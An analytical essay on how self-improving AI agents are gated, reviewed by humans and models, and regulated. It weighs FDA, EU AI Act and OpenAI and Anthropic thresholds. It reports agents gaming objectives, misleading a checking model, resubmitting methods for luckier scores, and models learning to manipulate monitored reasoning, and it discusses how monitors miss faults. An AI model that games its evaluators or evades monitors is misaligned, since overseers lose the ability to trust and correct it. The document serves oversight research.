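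Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original level.

The drops in the memory and workflow experiments were large enough that testing even a small set of harmful requests in the gate would probably have revealed them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends a broader check, in which the gate compares the system's behaviour on a fixed set of probes before and after each change. If a change keeps the system useful but gives its tools more authority, skips a required confirmation or weakens refusals, the gate should restrict it, quarantine it or send it for review. The probes would still cover only the kinds of harm someone thought to include.

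### Infinity Machine: grading out of reach

The gate for the research agent in *Infinity Machine* relies mainly on measured performance. The system also protects its kernel and keeps hidden test data outside the sandboxes where its agents work. The gate accepts a change to the agent if scores on two groups of tasks fall by no more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times the incumbent's. If a score rises by more than 0.3, the gate holds the change for a person to review, because a gain that large may mean something is wrong with the test.

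So far, only one change that the system derived from its own experience has gone through the full gate. It added four pieces of advice, such as not repeating searches that had already failed. The score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on the first group of tasks and stayed at 1.000 on the second. But the cost rose to 2.02 times the incumbent's, so the gate rejected the change. The gate worked as its designer intended, but a single rejection on cost is almost no evidence of whether it would catch an unsafe change.

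The rule for unusually large gains could not have triggered in this case, because scores run from 0 to 1 and an agent that already scores 0.927 can't gain 0.3. The limits compare each change only with the current incumbent, so small changes can add up. Three accepted changes in a row, each costing 1.5 times as much as the last version, would more than triple the cost, and small losses in performance could accumulate in the same way.

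Hiding the test data didn't make the grading reliable either. The operator wrote the grading programs for the research tasks, and agents could exploit two of the hidden test sets for a full iteration before he fixed them. Agents raised their scores through objective hacking four times, although in two cases they had described the loophole in their own notes or reports.

The clearest failure occurred when an agent wrote the evaluator. Normally a person must approve an agent's proposed evaluator, but in the system's autonomous mode, three machine checks replace that approval. One tests the evaluator on known cases, another has an agent try to trick it, and the third has an agent verify the final answer without seeing the evaluator. In one run, the task was to build a sorting network with as few comparisons as possible. The agent wrote the scoring scale backwards, so a poor network with 186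 comparisons scored 1.0, while a record-breaking one with 179 would have scored 0.364.

None of the checks caught the error, because they tested whether the evaluator recognised valid networks and not whether it ranked them correctly. The search found no record-breaking network, so the mistake did no harm. The operator had once reversed a scale himself, but noticed before any agent started on the task.

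### Ouroboros: models that review the change

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026) describes a coding agent that can rewrite nearly all of its own harness. Its gate relies mainly on review by language models. The system first runs automatic checks and takes a digital fingerprint of the proposed edit. A panel of models then reviews the edit against a written constitution. If too few reviewers respond, the edit can't count as having passed cleanly. The system fingerprints the edit again before accepting it, so the agent can't swap in different code after the review.

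Reading a change can reveal problems that no test covers, such as a deleted permission check, but only if the reviewers recognise them. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that language-model reviewers "can share blind spots with the agent". Adding models to the panel helps only if they make different mistakes. *ModularRSI* (2026) separates the reviewer from the agent even less, because the agent that modifies the code also reviews the modification. The system then runs the new version on just two randomly chosen tasks. A model that reviewed the permission shortcut before the service changed might reasonably have approved it, and AFlow's workflow also looked harmless.

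The owner's settings affect how much the Ouroboros reviewers see. In one setting, an additional reviewer considers the whole repository, while in another the panel sees only the edit and its immediate context. The narrower review could miss a change that is harmful only in combination with code elsewhere. The most permissive mode lets the agent edit protected files if the reviewers approve. Rollbacks need no new review because they restore versions already approved. This makes recovery faster, but it assumes the earlier approval is still valid, which was often untrue in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

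A public deployment called Hope ran for 161 days to 6 August 2026. In that time it made 1,085 commits (saved changes) to its own code, and the gate reviewed 1,522 attempts. The reviewers blocked 63.5% of recent attempts, but that rate doesn't show whether they blocked the right changes. Razzhigaev and colleagues don't report how many accepted changes later proved harmful. The system's strong benchmark results don't settle this either, because those runs used frozen versions that couldn't modify themselves.

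Two of the controls don't depend on the reviewers' judgment. The agent can't raise its own spending limit with its ordinary tools, and an emergency command stops all its processes before the agent handles the message containing the command. Both controls limit the damage from a bad change that the panel approves, but the emergency command helps only if someone notices the problem and uses it. Researchers could estimate how often the panel approves bad changes by planting known faults in proposed edits and counting how many pass review.

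## The argument for human review before a system changes itself

The engineer at the invoicing company reviews the maintenance agent's work at nine, hours after the changes have merged. The argument for human review is that some changes should not merge until she has reviewed them. A 2024 consensus statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety goes further, saying that AI systems should copy or improve themselves only with explicit human approval and help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites that statement and adds that approval without understanding is meaningless.

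A statement of principle doesn't show where someone could reasonably disagree with it. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Changes to a system's code or evaluation criteria carry into its later versions.
2. Automatic evaluators miss some harmful changes.
3. Nothing inside the loop can reliably find the evaluator's errors.
4. Correcting a harmful change later can cost more than reviewing it beforehand.
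5. People can catch enough of what the evaluator misses.

Therefore, some changes should wait for a person.

This argument is a reconstruction, and none of the sources gives all five premises. It concludes only that some changes need human review, so it would still hold if most edits didn't. Showing that reviewers catch almost no problems would refute it.

### What carries forward, and what evaluators miss

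The first premise, that changes carry forward, is nearly true by definition, since a loop whose changes disappeared would not be a self-improvement loop. The objection is that this gives too little support for requiring review. Good changes also carry forward, so holding one back delays whatever later versions would have built on it. A later edit may also remove a bad change before it does any harm.

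That reply works better for an ordinary edit than for a change to the criteria, which affects work that the edit never touched. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give an example from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. People currently write the metrics that agents optimise against. Once agents write the metrics too, a flaw in one will spread to all the later research that uses it. Anthropic describes a similar possibility: if models build their successors, today's rare cases of misalignment could become more frequent and less understood until people lose control. It also considers a better outcome, in which the models find solutions to alignment that people have missed.

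Evaluators can miss problems. The permission-checking programs passed every test but were unsafe once the rules changed. Language models that review code also miss bugs. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested this by planting one bug in each of five short functions. Claude caught textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. When recognising the bug required knowledge of the field, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function. One function calculated a rate with the wrong interpolation method. In all five runs, Claude questioned whether the data was sorted and then declared the code correct. A panel of four models from three families had the same range of detection rates.

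Those reviewers had no specification, though, and a person without one might have done no better. A clearer description of what the code should do can sometimes keep faults from being missed, and someone can write it once instead of reading every change.

### Errors that look the same from inside

As with the Ouroboros panel, adding automatic checks to an evaluator that misses things helps only if the checks make different mistakes. Suppose ten reviewers each miss a certain kind of fault 30% of the time. If their misses are independent, all ten will miss it about six times in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that the fault falls in a blind spot they all share, the combined miss rate is at least 5%, no matter how many reviewers with the same blind spot are added.

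Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI systems are especially likely to share blind spots, because many have the same weights, training data and training process. They imagine ten research papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, a safety assessment that counts them as independent results would be badly overconfident, even if each paper is otherwise correct.

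A-Evolve-Training detected that its own development score had become misleading, but people had told it which other score to rely on. This suggests that a loop can find some of its evaluator's errors if it has access to information from outside the loop.

The outside check could be a set of hidden tests or a proof checker that the system can't edit, rather than a person. The premise about errors inside the loop therefore supports an independent check, but the argument needs a further reason for that check to be human. One reason is that somebody has to decide what the hidden tests should measure. This supports having a person approve changes to the criteria, but it gives little support for human review of routine changes, such as an edit to a search script.

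### Changes that are easy to undo

Most changes to a harness are reversible, which is the best reason for allowing them without prior human review. Reversibility also fits the view that supervised loops are ordinary engineering. *RSI Is the New AGI*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a split between people who call for drastic measures against recursive self-improvement and people who caution that unrealistic fears will undermine the good AI can do. Some observers in the CSET report see current AI research as people using ordinary tools. Someone with that view could point out that software teams have for years merged code because it passed automated tests, and that they revert a change that turns out badly, whoever wrote it.

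This seems right for many edits. If the new search script makes the agent slower, the engineer can restore the old one in a minute. But restoring a file doesn't reverse what happened while the bad version was running, such as refunds an agent paid without permission. Reversal also depends on someone noticing the problem, and a weakened test can hide it. Bodkin and colleagues note that if a flaw reaches a trained model, correcting it means retraining the model, assuming anyone detects the flaw.

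Bowkis and colleagues also argue that trial and error can correct a mistake too late to prevent harm. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether", but this mistake did little damage before experiments and new theory corrected it. A company relying on an overly optimistic safety assessment, however, could deploy a dangerous model before anyone corrects the error.

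Whether review beforehand is worth it depends on the change. A simple way to compare the costs is:

*q* × *d* × *K* > *r*

Here *q* is the chance that a change is harmful and passes the automatic checks, *d* is the share of such changes that a reviewer would catch, *K* is the extra cost of correcting one later, and *r* is the cost of the review, including any delay. Suppose a review costs $80 and the reviewer catches half of the harmful changes. For a new search script, *q* might be 2% and *K* $500, so the review is worth $5. For an edit to the tests, *q* might be 5% and *K* $20,000, because every later patch depends on them. That review is worth $500.

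The numbers are invented, but they show why reversibility weakens the argument for review without refuting it. The result also depends heavily on *d*. If the engineer caught only one harmful test edit in twenty, her review would be worth $50 and would no longer cover its cost.

### Delay and competition

At the invoicing company, the delay would be small. Thursday's test edit merged at 3:20 a.m., so holding it until the engineer arrived at nine would have delayed it by five hours and forty minutes. Delays would matter more at an AI laboratory, which makes far more changes, has competitors, and already has a bottleneck at review.

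The main published arguments about competition concern pauses in development, which are much more drastic than waiting for approval. Anthropic writes that an effective slowdown would probably be good, but that it could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. If only one company paused, that would mostly change which company was ahead. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but acknowledges that verification would be hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

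OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, is more worried about the current speed. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he considers defence the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, because people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure computer systems and protect against other AI agents. But he doesn't accept this as an excuse for recklessness, and he believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards. He sees keeping people part of the improvement process as the core challenge in automating AI research.

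His essay also shows the pressure that makes this difficult. He writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier, even though he doubts that greatly accelerating the field is the right collective choice. Any reviewer inside such a company would face the same pressure whenever a change was waiting for review.

A gate that holds one kind of change delays much less work than a pause, so these arguments count against it only weakly. They count more if many changes are held or if other work can't continue without them. Holding a change to a training recipe might delay a whole team, while holding a change to an agent's pass threshold probably wouldn't. Competition therefore gives companies a reason to choose carefully which changes they hold, but no reason to believe that the unreviewed ones are safe.

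### How much people review when AI writes the code

Human review depends on people catching enough of what the evaluator misses, which they can do only if they look. Fortune reports that in mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues warn that systems able to modify themselves could evolve far faster than people can audit or interpret. They see the central challenge as balancing the benefits of such systems against how much trust people are willing to place in them, including trust without continuous checking. They don't conclude that a person should approve every change, but they acknowledge that safeguards such as sandboxes may become strained or infeasible as the systems grow more capable.

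The most detailed evidence on review capacity comes from an ordinary software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, using AI tools with no spending limit. By April 2026, each active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Because the staff had also grown, the total was 3.1 times as high, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high.

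| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

People were still reviewing pull requests, though the percentages make it look as if they had stopped. If the shares and the totals have roughly the same starting point, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before.

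An approval without comment may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong. The study also has some evidence against careless approval. After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. When people reviewed AI-written code, they seem to have looked at it at least as closely as at other code, but they reviewed a smaller share of pull requests overall.

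The company's code did not get obviously worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is a problem for the argument for human review, because if reviewers had been catching many serious faults, a large drop in coverage should have let more of them through. The AI reviewers may have caught them instead, or the measures may be too coarse, since they miss outages, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. He et al. interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out other drawbacks.

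The study covers one company, whose developers were mostly changing a product, not the AI system that wrote the code. It is good evidence that human review doesn't keep pace by itself, but it doesn't directly show how well people would review a small number of changes that a gate had selected for them.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code had their pull requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Bodkin and colleagues found more code but fewer review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects, with far fewer on work from automated accounts. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. These findings all describe current practices, which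 a company could change.

### Approval by habit

Even with enough time, a reviewer may approve a change because the system is usually right. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it properly. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a hypothetical example from a review process with several agents. One agent links a minor visual change to an unrelated issue, and the change's author accepts the link because the description looks authoritative. Later agents then summarise the change incorrectly and assign reviewers with the wrong expertise. A human still reviews the change, but everything the reviewer sees is based on the original mistake.

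Experiments support parts of this worry:

- Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, with no significant average gain in efficiency. Shen and Tamkin ran these randomised experiments in 2026, and Bodkin and colleagues cite them as a warning about the skills that reviewers need.
- Expert developers who received reviews written by a language model found more minor problems but no more serious ones. They also saved no time and felt no more confident. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports this controlled study and describes the AI reviews as redirecting the developers' attention.
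- People who feel accountable for a decision check more and show less automation bias, according to a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others that Bodkin and colleagues also cite.

None of these experiments measured how often people wrongly approve an agent's changes to its own harness or tests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) notes that some effects of AI-written pull requests on reviewers, including automation bias and fatigue, still need controlled studies. For now, any estimate of the problem's size is a guess based on similar tasks.

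The accountability result suggests that the design of a review matters. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", which resemble the oral examination of a thesis. An independent auditor picks an important piece of work, and the people responsible have to explain it without help from AI. They must thoroughly understand its design and behavior and be familiar with its results, but they don't have to explain a neural network's inner workings better than anyone else in the industry can. If they fail, development of that work stops until they can show that they understand it. A team that fails repeatedly can lose its permission to release anything.

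Audits like these would discourage approval by habit, but they cover only a sample of contributions. If auditors examine 5% of contributions at random, and a team has approved 20 that it doesn't understand, the chance of selecting at least one of those 20 is about 64%. That is enough to expose a bad habit over time but not to reliably stop a particular harmful change, so a company would still need to hold the changes it is most worried about for review.

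### Whether AI could review better

Human review can be flawed and still be worthwhile, as long as it adds something to the alternative. Increasingly, that alternative is review by another AI system, which doesn't tire as a person does. Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change to its codebase. The company looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which expert engineers had let through, and found that such a review would have caught roughly a third of them before release.

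This is good evidence that Claude finds bugs that people miss. It doesn't show whether Claude or people are better reviewers, because the sample includes only bugs that got past people. Bugs that people caught, and that Claude might have missed, never caused an incident, so they aren't in the sample. Claude would also have missed about two-thirds of the bugs that are.

AI reviewers may also check things that people don't. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) collected scientists' opinions of AI-written reviews of research papers. Some scientists were impressed that the AI had opened a paper's code and found errors in it, and one commented that a human reviewer would not have done so.

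*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and UC Berkeley, reports a more ambitious test of AI judgment. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method, another copy of Claude checked the code against the rules, and the agent trained the model for about half an hour. A separate evaluator then scored the result, rejecting methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. It kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

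Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference in a comparison of 30 runs with one and 30 without.

The researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison. People had one attempt, without seeing results, while the agents' score came from the best of about 150 methods and so benefited from luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the test of general abilities and scored above zero, which suggests that the lack of feedback mattered a lot. Still, the agents' methods also worked on the hidden benchmark and on larger models, so their gains weren't just luck.

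In a smaller study, the same team had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. People chose the goals but not the individual changes. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released model.

The cheating is the part most relevant to the argument for review. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, it had tried to mislead the copy of Claude that checked its proposals. No confirmed cheat became a reported method, so the automatic safeguards appear to have worked. But the 2.4% excludes any cheating the monitor missed, and the researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The monitor also read the agents' chains of thought, the written reasoning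 that models produce as they work. Pachocki reports that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on this kind of monitoring, partly because models are getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner limit their conclusions to problems that existing benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the most promising ones. This weakens the case for having a person approve each training method, but leaves the case for having a person approve the benchmarks mostly intact, because the experiment depended on people choosing them well.

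### Questions that a person can answer

The reasons for not relying on AI judgment can also apply to human reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on human feedback teaches a model to produce work that looks correct to people, so the errors that remain are the ones people are least likely to notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, and a reviewer used to human mistakes might not think to check for them. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for. Bowkis and colleagues therefore don't expect more human review to be enough. They write that better training for reviewers and clearer presentation would help, but that some research may eventually depend on arguments people can't follow.

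They mainly concern tasks with no clear criteria for success, such as judging whether a large body of research shows that a model is safe. Many questions about a harness change are much narrower. An engineer may not know whether a rewritten prompt will improve an agent's work over the next month, but she can probably see that an edit deletes a permission check or lowers a pass mark from 31 to 29. She can also ask why a test now expects a different total.

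Reviewers are therefore most likely to catch enough problems when they are asked a specific question and shown the actual edit. Tests can usually determine whether a new version is better, but people have to decide whether the tests should still count something as a failure, because that depends on what the company wants. This division doesn't cover every case, since AFlow's workflow looked harmless and would probably have passed human review too.

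### Who checks the reviewer?

If an evaluator needs a reviewer because it might be wrong, the reviewer seems to need one for the same reason. *Hyperagents* describes a similar regress in how systems are improved. Adding a higher-level system to improve the one that makes the changes only moves the problem up a level, so Zhang and colleagues let the system edit itself. That solution doesn't carry over to evaluation, because a system that approves its own standards has no independent check. Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluation fixed in their main experiments, though they see making it editable as a promising direction.

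The reviewer only has to make different mistakes from the evaluator, not be infallible, so the regress isn't fatal. If the evaluator misses 10% of harmful changes and she independently catches half of those, 5% get through. A second reviewer who catches half of the remainder would reduce that to 2.5%. At some point another reviewer would cost more than the remaining harm, and a company can stop adding reviewers there even though it hasn't solved the regress.

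The calculation fails if the reviewer's mistakes aren't independent, which can happen even while she remains part of the process. Some of the scientists who assessed AI-written reviews checked the claims with Claude Code. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who described having no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read another's output. A person who approves a change because a second copy of the model has endorsed it adds formal approval but little scrutiny. To add more scrutiny, she needs some information that didn't come from the system under review, such as the edit itself or a complaint from a customer.

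Planting known faults could show whether a human reviewer helps, just as it could test the Ouroboros panel. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Chan and others have proposed tests of this kind, in which an AI system deliberately tries to subvert research, but they emphasize whether automated oversight would notice. The same method could be used with people to estimate *d*, the share of harmful changes that a reviewer catches. The argument depends on *d* more than on any other number, and there is hardly any evidence for its value. Holding test edits for the invoicing company's engineer would be worth the delay if she caught half of the weakened tests, but if she caught one in twenty, the company would do better to stop the agent from editing the tests at all.

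## Which changes need a human, and what existing rules say

If the invoicing company's engineer can review only a few changes each morning, the gate needs a rule for picking them. The rule must work before anyone knows whether a change is harmful, so it has to use something the gate can check at that point, such as which file the change touches. There are at least five possible triggers for review, and each catches some changes and misses others.

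| Trigger | A change it catches | A change it misses |
|---|---|---|
| What is changed | Thursday's rewritten test | A new search script that stops logging errors |
| Whether it can be undone | The supplier trains its next model on the agent's logs | A weakened test, because restoring the file takes a minute |
| How far it spreads | The agent publishes a skill that other companies' agents use | A faulty permission check in one small program |
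| How unusual the gain is | An edit after which the agent suddenly solves all 40 jobs | A permission shortcut that saves about as much work as most edits do |
| How capable the system is | A new model that finds loopholes the old one missed | A weak model with permission to edit the tests |

### What each trigger is good for

The first trigger sorts changes by whether they affect the output, the harness, the improvement procedure or the evaluator. It is the easiest to apply, because a gate can usually classify a change by its file path. *Infinity Machine* follows a simple version by keeping the graders in its protected kernel.

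The improvement procedure is the hardest of the four to classify. In *Infinity Machine*, the kernel also holds the rules for choosing parents and search strategies, but the agent can edit its own method for proposing changes. The operator added new search strategies by hand three times. His own rules count these as changes to the kernel, and he acknowledges that they shaped later results. A protected part can still change, as long as only a person changes it.

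Some changes also fall into two categories. When an agent in that system asks for a new tool, a second agent writes the tool and its tests, and the kernel runs those tests before anyone can use the tool. The tool is part of the harness, and its tests are part of an evaluator. A gate can apply the stricter of the two categories' rules to the whole of such a change.

Judging changes by how easily they can be undone can lead to the opposite conclusion. At the invoicing company, a bad search script wastes a night's work. A bad rounding fix goes live three hours before the engineer reads the summary, and by then customers may have received wrong invoices. By this measure the product change is riskier, even though it never touches the agent. The company doesn't have to review every product fix; it could release the code at ten instead of six, after the engineer has read the summary.

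It is hard to judge how far a change will spread when an agent proposes it, because a script that one agent uses today may be in every team's toolkit next month. It is easier to review the change again when someone copies it to a new place. A change to an evaluator spreads over time instead, because the test applies to every later patch.

An unusual gain is a useful warning only if the score has room to rise. The maintenance agent's score on 40 jobs can easily differ by three or four between two runs of the same version, so a sensible rule might hold any rise of eight or more for human review. An agent that solves 31 jobs would then trigger the rule only by reaching 39 or 40. A better rule might compare the gain with the agent's prediction. *Infinity Machine*, which holds gains above 0.3 for human review, also requires its meta agent to predict which failures an edit will fix. It uses those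 predictions to decide how often to rely on that meta agent, but a gate could also hold any edit whose results differ greatly from its prediction.

Capability is a property of the whole system, so it can't show which of an agent's thirty pull requests needs review, but it can determine how strict the other triggers should be. A more capable model may get more harmful changes past the automatic checks and write changes that a reviewer can't follow. The National Law Review proposes that companies classify systems by how independently they operate, and require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. A model that drafts emails would need little more than ordinary oversight. Because this standard depends on a system's permissions as well as its capability, it would also cover a weak model that can edit its tests.

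In the earlier cost comparison, reversibility and spread mostly affect *K*, the cost of correcting a harmful change later. An unusual gain is evidence about *q*, the chance that a change is harmful and passes the checks. What is being changed affects both *K* and *q*, so it makes sense to start with that criterion and use the others to add to the list of changes that need a human.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

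Regulators of medical software face a similar problem. A manufacturer may want to retrain a diagnostic model every few months, and a full application for each new version would take too long. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with the original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe three things:

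1. the changes that the manufacturer intends to make;
2. how it will develop, validate and implement them;
3. what effect they are likely to have.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application each time. The guidance also sets out labelling and quality-system duties, and covers when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

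Consider a hypothetical company that sells software for detecting wrist fractures in adults' X-rays. Its plan allows retraining on images from new scanners, provided that each version finds at least 92% of the fractures in a fixed test set and wrongly flags no more than 10% of healthy wrists. The company retrains the model with images from a new scanner. The new version finds 94% of the fractures and wrongly flags 8% of healthy wrists, so the company can release it under the plan.

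In June the company wants the software to read children's X-rays too. This is outside the plan, however well the new version scores, because the plan covers only adults. A retrained version for adults that finds 91% of fractures is also outside the plan, because it fails the agreed test. The company can't just lower the limit to 90%, because the limit is part of the plan, and a manufacturer generally has to go back to the FDA to change the plan.

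The arrangement resembles bounded self-refinement. The system can change, but an outside body has approved the criteria, and the manufacturer can't alter them alone. A person reviews the range of permitted changes once, which takes far less time than reviewing each change. In 2024 draft guidance for medical devices in general, the FDA argued that such plans could reduce both its own workload and that of manufacturers.

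The approach works best if the manufacturer can describe the changes beforehand, as in "retrain on images from new scanners." A plan to "make any edit to the code that raises the score," which is roughly what the Darwin Gödel Machine does, doesn't specify the changes, so a reviewer who approved it would be relying entirely on the test. Manufacturers would also like somewhat more freedom. In a webinar on the guidance, FDA staff said public comments had included requests to allow more types of change.

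### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43 excludes changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

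An applicant-ranking system might relearn its weights every month from recent hiring decisions. If the provider documented this process and the system's performance limits in the first assessment, monthly updates within those limits don't need a new assessment. If the provider starts selling the system for choosing which employees to dismiss, it needs a new assessment because its purpose has changed. A small, unplanned repair isn't a substantial modification if it affects neither compliance nor purpose.

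The two regimes differ on the middle case. The fracture software's plan works as a list of permitted changes, and any change outside it requires a new assessment of whether the FDA must review it. The EU definition depends on a change's effects, so someone has to judge whether an unplanned change affected compliance. The provider often makes that judgment, since it carries out the conformity assessment itself for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring. The FDA, by contrast, reviews a change control plan before it takes effect.

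Neither regime would cover the overnight maintenance agent, which is not a medical device and does none of the work that the Act lists as high-risk. But the company could borrow the idea by writing down which kinds of harness edit may merge automatically, which tests those edits must pass and who may change the tests. A person would then approve that document instead of each edit.

### OpenAI's thresholds

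The leading AI companies mostly use the capability trigger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". The framework accepts either of two signs of this:

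- a superhuman research-scientist agent, which is the leading indicator;
- a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from the company's o1 model to o3, in one-fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. This is the lagging indicator.

The table of self-improvement thresholds requires only stronger security controls at High, whereas at Critical OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Elsewhere, the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response for any model that reaches High in any category.

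The lagging indicator would come very late. The framework's example of a fivefold speedup is a new generation every four weeks. If "several months" means three, the laboratory would have built about three generations by the time the indicator was met. The leading indicator could give an earlier warning, but only if people agree on what it means. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the framework doesn't explain how a "superhuman" research scientist differs from today's narrow superhuman performance. It also notes that the system card for GPT-5.5 names outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), but none for self-improvement.

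OpenAI has already applied a Critical threshold, though in cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet it. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks, held back its largest planned run and kept many Astra-related workloads on hold until they could meet a stricter security standard. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation and described stronger safeguards for releasing the model. The project therefore continued under new conditions after a partial pause. OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so its thresholds for self-improvement may change.

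Under the current version, OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, disclose the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. This rule is based on the competition argument from the previous section.

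People make the final decisions under this framework. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. But they decide about a model, not about each change the model makes. The framework partly accounts for harness changes by testing models with the best available scaffolding and treating any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If an agent keeps improving its own harness, that lower bound could quickly become outdated.

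In late November 2026 OpenAI suggested that shared standards between companies might rest largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass successive capability thresholds. The first criteria would focus on how easily people can monitor a model. Perplexity is attractive because it gives one number for very different models. But it measures only the model, so an agent could rewrite its entire harness and become much more effective without changing the model's perplexity. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would have to detect such improvements.

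### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework. The policy's threshold for AI research is much lower than OpenAI's Critical level. In version 3, the threshold was AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic revised this wording in version 3.1 because it could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers.

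The two readings could lead to very different answers. Anthropic's staff were already reporting that AI made them several times as productive, so the company might have passed the second threshold while still being some way from the first. Anthropic uses the first reading. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company declared this threshold met in November, based on what it expects from future models.

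It is less clear what the declaration obliges Anthropic to do. The policy relies heavily on risk reports, in which the company explains why it considers its risks acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who complains that version 3 abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company can't provide enough assurance. If he is right, crossing Anthropic's threshold triggers more explanation but no automatic halt, while OpenAI's stricter consequence applies only at a much higher level of capability.

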